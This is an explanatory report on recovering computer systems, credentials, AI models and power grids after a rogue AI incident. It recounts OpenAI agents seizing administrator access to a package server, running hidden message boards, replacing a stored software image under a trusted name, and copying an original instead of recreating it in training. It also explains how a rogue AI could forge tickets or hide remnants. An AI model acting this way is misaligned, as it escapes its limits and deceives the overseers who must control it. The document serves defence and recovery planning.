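With c at $10,000 and L at $10 million, the best backup is 79 days old if the median is 14 days, and 306 days old if the median is 122 days. Even the 306-day-old backup would have an 18% chance of having been made after entry. Few hospitals could work with patient records ten months out of date. If they rebuild their programs separately, they can check and restore last week's records without restoring last week's programs.

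### What the dates at OpenAI would have meant

The table applies real dates from the compromise of OpenAI's package server to four hypothetical backups. Agents first gained administrator access on 26 June 2026, and responders discovered the compromise on 5 July. The date of the first stray file is less clear. OpenAI's narrative describes an agent accidentally leaving a file on the server on 8 May while trying to reach the internet, but the timeline in the same document puts the first file on 20 April, which is the date used in the table.

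| Hypothetical backup | Age on 5 July | Chance of postdating entry, 14-day median | Chance of postdating entry, 122-day median | What it would have contained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 April | 77 days | 2% | 65% | No known files from agents |
| 7 May | 59 days | 5% | 72% | At least one stray file |
| 25 June | 10 days | 61% | 94% | Six weeks of agents' messages, but no known administrator accounts |
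| 4 July | 1 day | 95% | 99% | Messages, administrator accounts and scripts for running commands |

The backup of 7 May would have looked fairly safe by the 14-day figure, but an agent had already written a file to the server. That file may have been harmless, since the agents were allowed to use the server and had not yet taken it over. The backup of 25 June could have misled responders more seriously. Restoring it would have removed the unauthorised accounts they found on 5 July, but brought back a message board that the leaders of the response did not know about.

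All four backups would also have contained the flaws that the agents exploited, so the team would have had to fix those flaws before reconnecting the server.

Responders should replace the general estimate with evidence from their own investigation once they have it. The AI may still have arrived before the earliest trace they find. Mandiant notes that organisations commonly keep logs for only 90 days, which is far too short to show how a BRICKSTORM intrusion began. If the first suspicious entry is also the oldest surviving log entry, the team knows only that the AI arrived on or before that day.

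OpenAI's server also shows why programs should not be restored from a backup. On 9 July, agents replaced a stored software image with their own and gave it the trusted original's name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other workload downloaded or ran it. But a later restoration could have put it into use, and an engineer who checked only the names would not have noticed the replacement.

### When a signed package is still malicious

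A package server mostly holds copies of other people's software, so engineers can erase it and download everything again if the publishers' versions are clean. The Shai-Hulud worm has repeatedly infected those versions on npm, a public library of packages for the JavaScript programming language. Snyk counts more than 500 infected packages in September 2025 and 492 in November, which together had 132 million downloads a month. On 11 May 2026, a new wave produced 373 malicious versions of 169 packages.

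The May wave included TanStack, a widely used set of tools for building websites. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) reports that the attackers published 84 malicious versions in six minutes. Each came with a signed record of which service built the package and from what source code. The signatures were valid, and the records correctly named TanStack's own project and release process, because the attackers' code had been running inside that process.

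According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mini Shai-Hulud Hits TanStack npm Packages*, the security company StepSecurity said that the affected TanStack packages had valid records at Build Level 3 of SLSA, a standard for describing how software is made. The organisation that maintains the standard accepts that the signatures were valid but says that the build service did not meet Level 3 (SLSA, 2026).

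At Level 2, a hosted service builds the package and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another. A build must not be able to reach the service's signing secrets, influence a later build, or plant files in storage that another build will use. SLSA says that the TanStack attack violated all three requirements, and that npm's built-in records reach only Level 2.

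SLSA has an interest in defending its standard, but the distinction is useful. Better isolation would have blocked this attack. SLSA also concedes that a Level 3 record cannot show whether the source code was safe. The claim that a builder meets Level 3 is weak evidence if a rogue AI has taken over the service making it.

Checking that the expected service had built each package would not have helped TanStack's users, because that service did build the malicious versions. An alert for packages from failed release runs might have helped, since the runs that published them were marked as failed. According to SLSA, such an alert would have caught the problem within minutes. Rebuilding the packages elsewhere and comparing the results might also have helped.

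Signed records help a recovery team reject packages from impostors, but they are weak evidence that the real builder was clean. The team therefore needs a restore point for downloads too. It can choose versions published before the AI could have reached the builder and check their hashes against a list saved at the time. Someone then has to examine each later security fix before the team adds it.

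### Building the same program twice

Two builds are hard to compare because the same source code often produces slightly different files. A build tool may insert the date, the name of the computer or a list of files in whatever order the disk supplied them. Developers make a build reproducible by removing such differences, so that anyone who uses the same source code and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical file. Two organisations can then build the software separately and compare hashes.

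SLSA recommends independent rebuilders, which build packages from the published source on their own computers. These rebuilders would not have shared the contaminated storage at TanStack, so their files would have differed from the malicious ones. If an AI had an independent one-in-ten chance of compromising each of three builders, it would have a one-in-a-thousand chance of compromising all three, but this calculation fails if they all use the same infected tool.

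Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained this problem in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Programmers write source code that people can read, and a program called a compiler translates it into the instructions a processor runs. A compiler also has source code, which its makers usually compile with an earlier version of the compiler.

Thompson described a compiler with two hidden parts. The first adds a secret password when the compiler compiles the program that checks passwords. The second adds both parts when the compiler compiles a new version of itself. The attacker can then delete both parts from the compiler's source code. Anyone who reads that source will find nothing wrong, but compiling it with the infected compiler produces another infected compiler.

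A recovery team could therefore rebuild every program from clean source code and still put back a remnant. Independent rebuilders would not notice if they had all downloaded the same infected compiler, because their files would match. This attack is much harder than the one on TanStack, because the hidden code has to recognise future versions of the compiler and modify them without breaking them. An AI that writes software well might manage it, and it would need to infect only a few widely used compilers.

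David A. Wheeler developed a test for this, called diverse double-compiling, which he presented in 2005 and extended in his dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). The test needs the suspect compiler, its source code and a second compiler that someone else wrote.

1. Engineers use the second compiler to compile the suspect compiler's source code. The result, which can be called the first-stage compiler, should behave like an honest version of the suspect one. Its own instructions will differ, because another compiler translated them.
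2. They use the first-stage compiler to compile the same source code again. This produces the second-stage compiler.
3. They compare the second-stage compiler with the suspect compiler, bit for bit.

If the suspect compiler has no hidden code, the two files should match, because both come from the same source code and the compilers that translated it follow the same rules. If it contains code that is missing from its source, the second-stage compiler will lack that code and the files will differ. The engineers also have to know how the suspect compiler was originally built, including its settings, or the files may differ even when there is no hidden code.

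Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including GCC, a large compiler used to build much of the world's free software. He also tested a small compiler containing a deliberate attack, and the comparison exposed the attack. The second compiler can have faults, as long as it has no hidden code that would affect this test.

That assumption is reasonable against a criminal who has altered one compiler. A rogue AI might have altered several, so a team should take its second compiler from a disk stored before the AI existed. The test also cannot detect malicious code in the source code itself, and an infected operating system could change the files while engineers compare them.

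### Starting from a program a person can read

Another approach, called bootstrapping, avoids existing compilers as far as possible. Engineers begin with a program small enough for a person to check byte by byte, and use it to build a slightly more capable one. After many such steps they have a modern compiler and the source code for everything in between.

In 2023 the GNU Guix project, which distributes a free operating system, announced in *The Full-Source Bootstrap* that it could build its software starting from a 357-byte program. The first stages do little more than turn typed numbers into instructions. Later stages build simple compilers, then an old version of GCC, then a current one.

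The chain still needed a working Linux kernel (the core of an operating system) and a much larger existing program to manage the steps. Somebody also has to trust the processor and read far more source code than the 357 bytes. Even so, bootstrapping removes the need for a trusted compiler file, whereas Wheeler's method requires one.

Few hospitals or power companies could do this work, and most don't need to. A handful of universities, software makers and government agencies could do it on separate equipment, then publish the hashes of the compilers and operating systems they build. Everyone else could check the hashes of their installation files against several of the published lists. This would work best if the organisations agreed on it beforehand and kept printed copies of the hashes, since a rogue AI might alter a list on a website.

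It would still cover only software with public source code that builds reproducibly. For commercial programs, the hospital would have to rely on the manufacturer to repeat the work internally. Until then, an installation disk from before the AI's arrival might be the best available source, despite its old flaws.

### Restoring AI models

Companies that use AI will also want to restore their models. Models don't fit the rule neatly because their weights are data but also determine what they do. Engineers cannot read through a trillion weights to check whether someone has changed a model's behaviour. A saved hash can show that the file is the one the developer stored, but the model may have already learned something dangerous by then.

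Nobody had restored the first message board, but OpenAI's agents started a second, perhaps because their model's training had overlapped with the first. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of that model and of models derived from it.

The overlap doesn't prove that the first board taught the model to build the second. OpenAI also found agents improvising other ways to communicate during training, and thinks the habit probably grew out of legitimate teamwork training. In one training run that contributed to the model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed fairly constant, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply. Attempts to probe the surrounding computer system also increased.

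A gradual change like this has no single starting date, as a break-in does. An earlier checkpoint from the same run would probably show less of the behaviour but might not be free of it. The developer would have to test several checkpoints and give up some of the abilities the model learned later.

Models can also pick up traits from each other's output, even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues tested this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write lists of numbers. After removing any output that didn't fit the required format, they trained a student model on 10,000 of these examples. The student started as the same model as the teacher, but without the instruction about owls. It named the owl as its favourite animal about 12% of the time before training and over 60% of the time afterwards.

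"Subliminal Learning" repeated the experiment with a teacher model that had learned harmful behaviour from examples of insecure code. It removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666, from the teacher's output and trained a student on the rest. Nearly 10% of the student's answers to open-ended questions were harmful or hostile, compared with none from the original model and under 1% from students trained on numbers from harmless teachers.

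The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for a simplified case. If the two models start with the same weights and the teacher has taken one small training step, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's output will generally move the student closer to what the teacher learned, and will never move it further away.

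These experiments were artificial. The traits were simple, and the students trained on large amounts of output from a single teacher. Nobody has shown that a complex plan to escape or return can pass through lists of numbers. A student can also learn bad behaviour by training on text that openly describes or demonstrates it, even when the student and teacher are unrelated models.

The findings still affect how a developer should choose a checkpoint. OpenAI plans to improve its filtering of synthetic data, meaning training data that models generate. If the filter examines only the content, it might let through a list of harmless-looking numbers from a rogue model. A safer filter would remove everything the rogue AI produced, regardless of content, but the developer can do this only if it has recorded where its data came from.

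The date of a checkpoint therefore matters less than how it was made. A model saved a year ago may be unsafe if its training data came from an early version of the rogue AI, while one saved last week may be safe if it has no connection to that AI. A developer could map which models started from the rogue AI's weights and which trained on its output, then restore the latest checkpoint from before either connection began. Models that share a starting point with the rogue AI and also trained on its output deserve the most suspicion.

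The developer also needs to test how the checkpoint it picks behaves without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to break into computer systems during a cyber test could fall more than a hundredfold when it used the instructions and software from its public products. An unsafe model might therefore look safe when tested with those instructions and software, and an engineer might later run it without them.

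The training tasks need repair as well. In one of OpenAI's tasks, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to copy the original instead, and the training system rewarded it for doing so. If a developer restores a clean checkpoint but resumes training on the same faulty tasks, the model may learn the same behaviour again.

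## Replacing credentials so that rebuilt machines stay closed

A server with clean firmware, new programs and carefully chosen data will still let the AI in if it accepts a password that the AI knows. Erasing a machine doesn't cancel the credentials used on it, because other computers check whether they are valid. When a developer logs in to a website from a laptop, the site may give the laptop a token and keep its own record that the token is valid. Wiping the laptop destroys that copy of the token but doesn't change the site's record, so anyone with another copy can still use it from any computer.

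### A token that outlived two rebuilt laptops

In mid-May 2026, the Romanian developer Ionut-Cristian Florescu wiped and reinstalled both his laptops as a precaution after hearing that the Shai-Hulud worm was spreading again. On 3 June, a variant called Miasma used one of his old tokens to plant malware in five of his repositories on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Florescu (2026) says in *Miasma worm, Part 2* that GitHub's command-line program had received the token on 17 January, 137 days earlier. Two-factor login did not help because it applies only when a person logs in, and a program that already has a token skips that step.

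The planted files were designed to collect another developer's credentials when that developer opened the project in an AI coding tool. On the main branch of each repository, the change appeared under the name of GitHub's automation account. Florescu later found a second set of changes on side branches, under his own name, with messages such as "Update deps" and dates as early as November 2023. Removing only the changes under the automation account's name would have left these in place. He advises searching every branch for the malware file itself.

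The security company SafeDep has confirmed much of this. Its *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* (2026), published before anyone knew how the worm had got in, documents the false author and shows that all five main-branch changes landed within 49 seconds. In a follow-up, *Miasma Worm*, SafeDep examined 808 such changes across many victims' repositories. All but three used the real maintainer's name, with dates running from 2013 to 2026.

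The token's age is less well supported. Florescu got it from a reply by GitHub's support staff, SafeDep repeats his account, and GitHub doesn't seem to have confirmed it publicly. No one has proved where the thief got the token, either. Florescu suspects a malicious package from the TanStack attack of 11 May, which came only days before he wiped the laptops.

Logging in again from the clean laptops gave him new tokens without cancelling the old one. GitHub groups tokens under an authorization, which is the user's permission for a program to act on their behalf. According to GitHub's *Token expiration and revocation*, revoking the authorization cancels every token under it. GitHub also cancels a token that nobody has used for a year, but a hidden copy of a rogue AI could wait eleven months and still use a stolen token. Suominen (2026), in *GitHub Tokens for GitHub CLI*, notes that revoking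 the command-line program's authorization cuts off every machine that ever logged in with it through a browser, which is ordinarily a nuisance but is what a recovery team wants after a theft.

Luckily, Florescu's tokens for publishing packages on npm had already expired, so the worm could not send malicious versions to his users.

### When some of the old credentials survive

Organisations with security teams can also fail to replace credentials completely. Trivy is a free program that checks software for known flaws. Bastion's *Trivy Security Scanner Hit Twice* (2026) attributes the theft of Trivy's credentials in February 2026 to an autonomous bot. The Trivy team replaced credentials on 1 March, but Aqua Security (2026), the company behind Trivy, later admitted that the replacement was incomplete. On 19 March, attackers used still-valid credentials to publish a malicious version of the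 scanner.

Bastion thinks the team missed at least one credential. Mondoo (2026) describes another possibility, that the replacement took a few days and an attacker could have used a token that was still valid during that time to steal the new secrets. The team could then have failed even if it had replaced every credential on its list. Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* concludes that responders should revoke all credentials simultaneously before issuing any replacements.

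A second intrusion can happen even after a team has cancelled every old credential. The Miasma worm also reached 73 Microsoft repositories, including one whose published package attackers had already infected on 19 May. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company StepSecurity traced both attacks to the same contributor's account. StepSecurity gives three possible explanations: nobody had fully replaced the account's credentials, the worm had stolen new ones from the same person, or it had used someone else's token and put this contributor's name on the change. Only the first involves a failure to cancel old credentials. If the second is right, the team could have cancelled them all and still lost the new ones a week later, because the contributor was still opening infected projects.

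### What cancels each kind of credential

Miasma searched for many kinds of credentials, including cloud keys, remote-login keys and the contents of password managers. Each kind is cancelled in a different place.

| Credential | What cancels it | What may leave it working |
|---|---|---|
| Password | Changing it in the directory or service that checks it, and ending open sessions | Reinstalling the PC |
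| Access token | Revoking it, or the authorization behind it, at the service that issued it | Logging in again or changing the password |
| Remote-login key | Deleting its public half from every server that accepts it | Deleting the private half from a laptop |
| Cloud role | Changing who may use the role, and rejecting sessions that began before a set time | Rebuilding the server that used it |
| Certificate | Revoking it, and making other machines check for revoked certificates | Issuing a new one |
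| Master key | Replacing it and rejecting everything signed with the old one | Changing every user's password |

A remote-login key comes in two halves. The user keeps the private half, and each server stores the public half in a list of keys it accepts. A cloud role is a set of permissions that a program takes on for a few minutes or hours, using temporary keys from the cloud provider. An AI that can still take on the role will get new keys when the old ones expire. A certificate is a signed statement that a key belongs to a particular machine, person or organisation.

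Restoring a backup can also bring back credentials that the team had cancelled. A user directory restored from last month's copy contains last month's passwords, and a restored server may contain its old list of remote-login keys. The team has to replace the passwords and keys after restoring the data, even if it already did so during the emergency.

### Master keys and the double reset

A master key signs other credentials, so anyone who steals the key can make new credentials that look genuine. Agents did this with the signing key of OpenAI's package server.

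The best-known example is the master key of a Windows domain, a group of computers that share a user directory like the one Maersk lost. The key comes from the password of a special account called krbtgt. WithSecure's *Keeping the attackers out* (2022) explains how the domain uses the key when someone opens a file on a server.

1. The employee logs in, and a domain controller issues a ticket that identifies them. The controller encrypts and signs the ticket with the master key.
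2. The employee's PC presents this ticket when it needs the file server. The controller recognises its own signature and issues a second ticket, signed with a key that belongs to the file server's account.
3. The file server checks the second ticket itself and opens the file.

The controller doesn't require the password again in the second step, so an AI with the master key can write its own ticket in the name of any user, including an administrator, and the controller will accept it as genuine. Changing all the users' passwords doesn't prevent this, because the forged ticket doesn't depend on them. An AI that has stolen the file server's key can forge the second ticket even after the team has replaced the master key, so the team has to replace both keys.

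The master key has to be reset twice because the domain accepts tickets signed with either of the last two keys. Suppose the AI has stolen key A. After the first reset, the domain uses key B but still accepts tickets signed with A, so that employees who are already logged in can keep working. After the second reset, it accepts only B and C, so tickets signed with A stop working. In *Reset Kerberos Ticket Granting Ticket (KRBTGT) Password Twice CM0050* (2025), CISA also tells administrators to check beforehand that the domain controllers are copying changes to one another correctly. Otherwise, one may keep using an old key.

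Microsoft's *Active Directory Forest Recovery* requires a ten-hour gap between the two resets of the krbtgt password. Tickets last ten hours by default, so every legitimate ticket signed with the original password will have expired before the second reset. Lancaster City Council's *Changing the "krbtgt" Account Password*, a routine procedure for a British local authority, allows 24 hours to be safe.

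The gap also leaves the AI's forged tickets working for at least ten more hours. FRSecure's *KRBTGT Password Reset Guide* advises never doing both resets in quick succession. All users would have to log in again, many servers would need restarting, which can destroy evidence, and the domain controllers might fall out of sync. These reasons are strong in a working office but weaker when the staff are already locked out, the servers are waiting to be rebuilt and the investigators have copied what they need. A team that has disconnected its domain can usually wait the ten hours safely, because an AI outside it cannot present a forged ticket.

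The two resets also achieve little if the AI still controls a domain controller, because the AI could read B and C as soon as the domain created them. Microsoft warns that resetting this key will probably not keep a previous intruder out by itself.

Other master keys can take longer to cancel, although they don't have this two-key memory. An organisation that issues its own certificates has a signing key that all its computers trust. If the AI has stolen that key, all of them must stop trusting it, including the printers and door controllers that nobody planned to rebuild. A team can save work by adding the new list of trusted keys to the known-good image before reimaging.

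### The order of work

The work starts after responders have disconnected the machines the AI used and preserved the evidence.

1. Build a clean administration machine. It should be new or have passed attestation, run a known-good image, and never have touched the old network. Nobody reads email on it.
2. Create the new master keys there and keep them off the old network. A Windows domain generates its own, so the team uses the clean machine to order the reset on a rebuilt domain controller.
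3. Cancel the old master keys and all other credentials, as nearly as possible at the same time.
4. Reissue credentials to services, then to machines, then to people.

If engineers skip the first step, they may type the new administrator password into a computer that records it for the AI. If they issue new credentials before cancelling the old ones, they risk repeating Trivy's experience. If they leave the master keys until last, the AI can use them to create new credentials for itself while the team replaces the others.

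Services come first, since nobody can log in until the login service works. Machines come next and people last, because people need somewhere safe to type their new passwords. An employee who gets a new password on Monday and a rebuilt PC on Thursday will probably use it on the old PC for three days.

Cancelling a stolen credential too soon can also do damage. Marinho (2026), in *Don't Revoke That Token Yet*, describes a worm that spread through npm in August 2026 and left a small program on infected computers. The program checked every 60 seconds whether the stolen GitHub token still worked. When the token failed, the program ran a command that the attacker could change remotely, so nobody could predict its effect. Infinum's *When Revoking a Token Wipes a Machine* reports that a similar program in an earlier worm would have erased a developer's entire home folder.

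Disconnecting the computer disarms the August trap, because the program reacts only to a refusal from GitHub and can't receive one offline. Marinho therefore tells responders to disconnect the machine, save the evidence and remove the malware before revoking the tokens. This order works well against a trap on a machine the team controls, but a rogue AI could run the same check from a computer elsewhere and keep using the stolen token while the team cleans. Once the team has disconnected every machine that might hold a trap, it has little reason to finish cleaning before it revokes the tokens.

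Mass cancellation also stops systems that nobody had linked to the incident. When GitHub disabled Microsoft's 73 repositories, it removed a tool that other organisations' automated processes depended on, and OpenSourceMalware reports that those processes stopped working. GitHub also suspended Florescu's account and took about four days to restore it, during which he could not remove the malware from his own repositories. A recovery team could lose its cloud account in the same way, so it would be safer to agree with the provider beforehand on how it will recognise the team, and to keep a sealed emergency credential that no everyday system has stored.

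Canceling every credential is usually safer than canceling only those investigators know the AI took, and Hugging Face also canceled more than the known ones. Investigators can list only the thefts that the logs reveal, and copying a key leaves the original in place, so nothing appears to be missing.

### Proving who an employee is

Once every password has stopped working, someone has to check each employee's identity before issuing a new one. Help desks often do this by telephone or video call. A rogue AI with recordings of staff meetings might imitate an employee's voice or face, and it could find the answers to security questions in the personnel files. Calling the employee back is little safer if the AI has altered the telephone list.

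After an attack on its systems, Ruhr University Bochum let people who had lost access identify themselves remotely. Its *Password change required* requires a form, an image of the front of an official identity card, and a mobile number or other email address where staff can send the password. This may be adequate against ordinary criminals, but an AI that can generate images could fake the picture of the card, and it would give its own phone number.

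After an attack in December 2019, Justus Liebig University in Giessen, Germany, made people collect new passwords in person. BBC News' *Thousands of students in Germany queue for email access* reports that 38,000 people had to go to the university gym in time slots set by date of birth. The university accepted passports, identity cards, residence permits and its own photo cards, but not driving licences, and nobody could collect a password for someone else. The university was following the German research network's rules and wasn't considering faked video, but the procedure would work against that too.

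Serving 38,000 people in five eight-hour days means serving 950 an hour. If each took two minutes, the gym would need 32 desks. In September 2024, Transport for London (TfL) also had to reset about 30,000 passwords in person, according to Cyber Daily's *TfL issues in-person password resets for its 30k staff* (2024). If each employee lost an hour to travelling and waiting, the total was 30,000 hours, or about 17 working years. TfL also said that its security measures would delay contactless payment at 47 more stations.

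Staff who work abroad or are ill need another arrangement. A company could send them to a branch office, or have two colleagues who have already collected their own passwords visit and vouch for them. Exempting people from the check because they are far away would let an impostor avoid it by claiming to be far away.

The desk also needs a reliable list of employees. A rogue AI that controlled the personnel system could have added fake employees, who would appear on any list printed from that system. A payroll record from before the AI arrived is safer, with managers vouching in person for anyone hired since. These checks can't detect a real employee whom the AI has persuaded to help it.

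### An illustrative timetable for 1,000 staff

The organisation, counts and times in this example are invented. The organisation has disconnected its network and rebuilt its domain controllers, and is now rebuilding its 1,200 computers.

| Credential | Illustrative count |
|---|---|
| Staff passwords | 1,000 |
| Open sessions on phones, PCs and websites | 5,000 |
| Computer certificates | 1,200 |
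| Passwords that services use | 150 |
| Access tokens | 600 |
| Remote-login keys | 300 |
| Cloud roles | 80 |
| Master keys | 5 |
| Total | 8,335 |

If the team cancelled these one by one and had a 0.1% chance of missing each, it would miss about eight on average, and the chance of missing none would be about one in 4,000. It is far safer to block credentials where they are accepted, by disabling all accounts, revoking whole authorizations and replacing the servers' lists of accepted keys with empty ones. A token that nobody remembered will then fail along with the rest. This still leaves outside services that aren't on anybody's list, such as a website that one department signed up for three years ago. The finance department may be able to find some of them from old invoices.

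| Time | Illustrative work |
|---|---|
| Day 1, 08:00 | Build three clean administration machines and create new master keys |
| Day 1, 14:00 | Reset the domain key for the first time and cancel all other credentials |
| Day 2, 08:00 | Reset the domain key again, 18 hours after the first reset |
| Day 2, from 09:00 | Check and readmit 40 people who run the recovery and the most urgent services |
| Days 2 to 5 | Reissue credentials to services, most urgent first |
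| Days 3 to 8 | Give each rebuilt computer a new certificate |
| Days 6 to 8 | Check the other 960 staff in person and hand each a rebuilt laptop |

Reissuing credentials to services would take six engineers about four days, if each service password took 30 minutes and each token or cloud role took ten. They could finish sooner if they didn't replace tokens that nobody asks for. Eight desks would need two and a half days to reissue credentials to the other 960 staff, at ten minutes per person.

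The engineers' work and the identity checks would take about 170 person-days, including an hour of lost time for each employee. Rebuilding 1,200 machines at Maersk's rate would take 2,940 person-days, so the checks are a small part of the total labour.

The team should also keep a record of cancelled credentials and set up an alert for any attempt to use one. Most alerts will come from forgotten scripts and old phones. An attempt from an unfamiliar address may mean that the AI, or someone else with the keys it stole, is still trying to get in.

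## Reconnecting in stages and deciding when to stop

After replacing its credentials, an organisation may have hundreds of clean machines with no outside connection. It is safer to reconnect them in groups, each small enough that the organisation could manage without it, and to watch each group before adding the next. Reconnecting every machine at once would be quickest, but if the team had missed a remnant of the AI, it could reach all of them within hours, and nobody would know which one it had come through.

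### Growing a clean network

Norsk Hydro grew its network from a small clean core after its ransomware attack. For a rogue AI, the procedure could go as follows.

1. Engineers connect the clean administration machines, a rebuilt login service and separate monitoring equipment. This core has no link to the old network or the internet.
2. The team writes down the conditions a machine must meet before it can join.
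3. A first group of perhaps ten machines joins, behind a barrier that lets them use the core's services but not change them.
4. A firewall limits the group's traffic to approved destinations.
5. The team watches the group for a fixed period.
6. If nothing suspicious happens, engineers remove the barrier and admit a larger group, which gets a new barrier and a full watching period of its own.

The conditions for reconnecting a machine should be specific enough for a stranger to check. Engineers must have reimaged the machine from an approved image and dealt with its firmware. Its attestation report must match the reference values, and its credentials must have been issued after the mass cancellation. It also needs a named owner and a list of the destinations it may contact.

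Banks have gone further than most industries in writing such conditions down, because they often have to decide whether to reconnect to a company that has suffered an attack. *Reconnection Framework Best Practice*, from the G7 Cyber Expert Group of financial authorities, recommends that each phase end with an outcome that everyone has agreed on beforehand. To finish the repair phase, a company must have restored its systems to a trusted state and be able to demonstrate this, so a machine that engineers remember cleaning would fail if they had no record of the work.

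A hospital's booking server might need to reach only four destinations: its database, the login service, a time server and a source of updates. The firewall would block and record all other connections, including any attempt by a hidden program to fetch a copy of the AI from an unfamiliar address. Limiting each machine's traffic also helps, because at 1 GB a day a 500 GB copy would take 500 days to arrive. The team needs a limit for the whole network as well, since a copy split across 500 machines could arrive in a day.

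The team has to check approved destinations as carefully as the machines, because even an approved destination can be a security weakness. OpenAI's agents reached the internet through a package server that they were allowed to use.

The size of each step largely determines how long reconnection takes. Suppose responders start with ten machines and monitor the network for 14 days before each expansion. Doubling the network each time would take 140 days to pass 10,000 machines. Multiplying it by ten each time would reach 10,000 in 42 days, but the last step would connect 9,000 machines at once.

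### Signs that should stop a stage

Before each stage, team members should decide what would make them stop reconnecting systems, because someone who has waited three weeks to get a payroll system back will be tempted to explain away a strange network connection. The rules below are one possible set, taken from ordinary security practice.

| Sign | Immediate response |
|---|---|
| A machine tries to contact an unapproved address and nobody can explain why | Isolate the machine and admit no others |
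| A cancelled credential turns up inside the clean network | Isolate the machine that used it and search its group |
| Large files or heavy processor use appear without a known cause | Isolate the machine and copy its memory |
| An administrator account or scheduled task appears that nobody recorded creating | Disconnect the whole group |
| A machine's attestation report changes although nobody updated it | Disconnect the whole group |
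| Two machines show the same fault and share only their installation image | Disconnect every machine built from that image |
| Monitoring stops, or two monitors disagree | Disconnect everything until the monitoring works |

The last rule follows a principle that Gruetzemacher proposes for automatic emergency cut-offs, that systems should end up disconnected if the cut-off mechanism is compromised. Failed attempts also count as signs; three preceded the relapse at OpenAI on 8 July, a day after its evaluations restarted.

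If the team disconnected a group at every alert, however, the network would never grow. If each of 1,000 machines gives a false alarm once every 1,000 days on average, the team will get about one a day, and the chance of going 14 days without one is less than one in a million. Most alerts should therefore stop new admissions only until someone has explained them.

The team also needs to know how much of the recovery to redo if something fails. One missing security fix may mean repairing a few machines, while a contaminated image means rebuilding everything made from it. The *Financial Services Sector Reconnection Framework* (2025), published by SIFMA, a trade association of US securities firms, advises companies to decide this before they reconnect. Under the framework, security staff may cut a link in an emergency, but the managers responsible for the affected business normally decide when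 to restore it.

That division suits banks, whose managers understand the cost of an outage. After a rogue AI incident, security staff should probably also have a veto over reconnection, since reinfection could harm people far outside the manager's business.

### What has to start first

The groups have to reflect dependencies as well as importance, because some services don't work without others. The usual order is power, telecommunications, clocks, network names, identity and then applications.

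Engineers correct the clocks early because security checks depend on the time. A Windows domain normally rejects a login from a computer whose clock is off by more than five minutes, and a certificate is valid only between two dates. Engineers restore name lookup next because computers use it to find the login service. Once people and programs can log in, engineers can start applications such as hospital record systems.

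The small services restored first, such as time and name lookup, should get the strictest checks. An AI that controlled the clocks might get a computer to accept an expired certificate. If it controlled name lookup, it could direct a clean machine to its own server.

The order also contains circles, in which two services each need the other to start first.

| Services | Why each needs the other | A way out |
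|---|---|---|
| Power and telecommunications | Grid operators need to talk to substations, and telephone exchanges need electricity once their batteries run out | Generators at exchanges, and radios for substation staff |
| Clocks and names | Computers often find their time server by name, and checking a signed name requires the right time | Set the first clock by hand or from a satellite receiver |
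| Names and identity | Windows login servers often hold the directory of names and use it to find one another | Start one login server with its own copy of the directory |
| Identity and virtual machines | The login service may run on a virtual machine that administrators must log in to start | Keep a sealed emergency account that works without the login service |
| Power and fuel | Backup generators need deliveries, and fuel depots need power for their pumps | Store fuel on site and keep hand pumps |

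Most of these solutions take little effort if someone prepares them beforehand. A circular dependency is harder to break if it is discovered during the emergency, because the instructions may be on a server that won't start. An organisation can look for circular dependencies by completely shutting down a test copy of its network and trying to restart it from printed instructions.

### Restarting an electricity grid

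Electricity companies already plan for this problem. Large power stations need electricity to run their own equipment before they can generate any. Restarting a grid without outside electricity is called a black start. *Grid planners put 'black start' technology to the test* (Sobczak, 2018) quotes the engineer Gary Seifert, who says that any generator bigger than 30 or 40 megawatts needs a smaller one to power it.

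1. A small diesel, gas or hydroelectric generator starts by itself.
2. Operators send its electricity along a chosen route, called a cranking path, to a larger power station.
3. They connect customers a few at a time. A sudden large demand would slow the generator, and its protection system would shut it down.
4. Several of these powered areas, called islands, grow separately. Operators join two islands once their voltage, frequency and timing match.

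Spain and Portugal had to reconnect their grids in stages on 28 April 2025, after what *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), by the European grid operators' association ENTSO-E, calls Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. In Portugal, two power stations with black-start contracts, Castelo de Bode and Tapada do Outeiro, each formed an island, a section of grid running separately from the rest. INESC TEC's *The Iberian Peninsula Power Grid Blackout* says operators first added demand in steps of about 5 megawatts.

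Lusa (2025), the Portuguese news agency, reports that some starts failed and operators had to rebuild islands. Portugal began receiving power through Spain again at 6.36 p.m. and had restored its transmission network by midnight. Spain finished at four the next morning. heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula* adds that several distribution companies and large customers had trouble communicating, which is the first circle in the table.

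When Spain and Portugal restarted their grids after the blackout, they could draw power from France and Morocco, as ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* reports, and nobody was attacking them. Both advantages might be missing after a rogue AI incident.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) studied the harder case of a black start during a cyberattack. Its RADICS programme aimed to restore power within seven days of a major attack, according to Daily Energy Insider. The University of Illinois built miniature substations on Plum Island, off Long Island, and joined them with real power lines. Tim Yardley, who led that work, says some of the tools relied on assumptions unlikely to hold in a real emergency (University of Illinois, *Illinois Principal Research Scientist examines power grid restoration*).

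In the scenario for the November 2018 exercise, parts of the US grid had been without power for a month, long enough to drain the batteries at power stations and substations. The participants formed two electricity companies. One was ordered to keep a disused laboratory, Building 257, powered whatever else happened. That company couldn't trust its computers, so it sent workers to operate the switches by hand.

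A team of researchers playing the attackers kept interfering. Newman (2018) reports that they once cut the power at all seven low-voltage substations, forcing the operators to start again from nothing. According to Defense One (2018), the operators' only remaining chance of powering the critical building was to route power from the company that was still running, one substation at a time. The security researchers had to keep that company free of malware throughout because it now supplied everyone else. A recovery team's core network has the same role.

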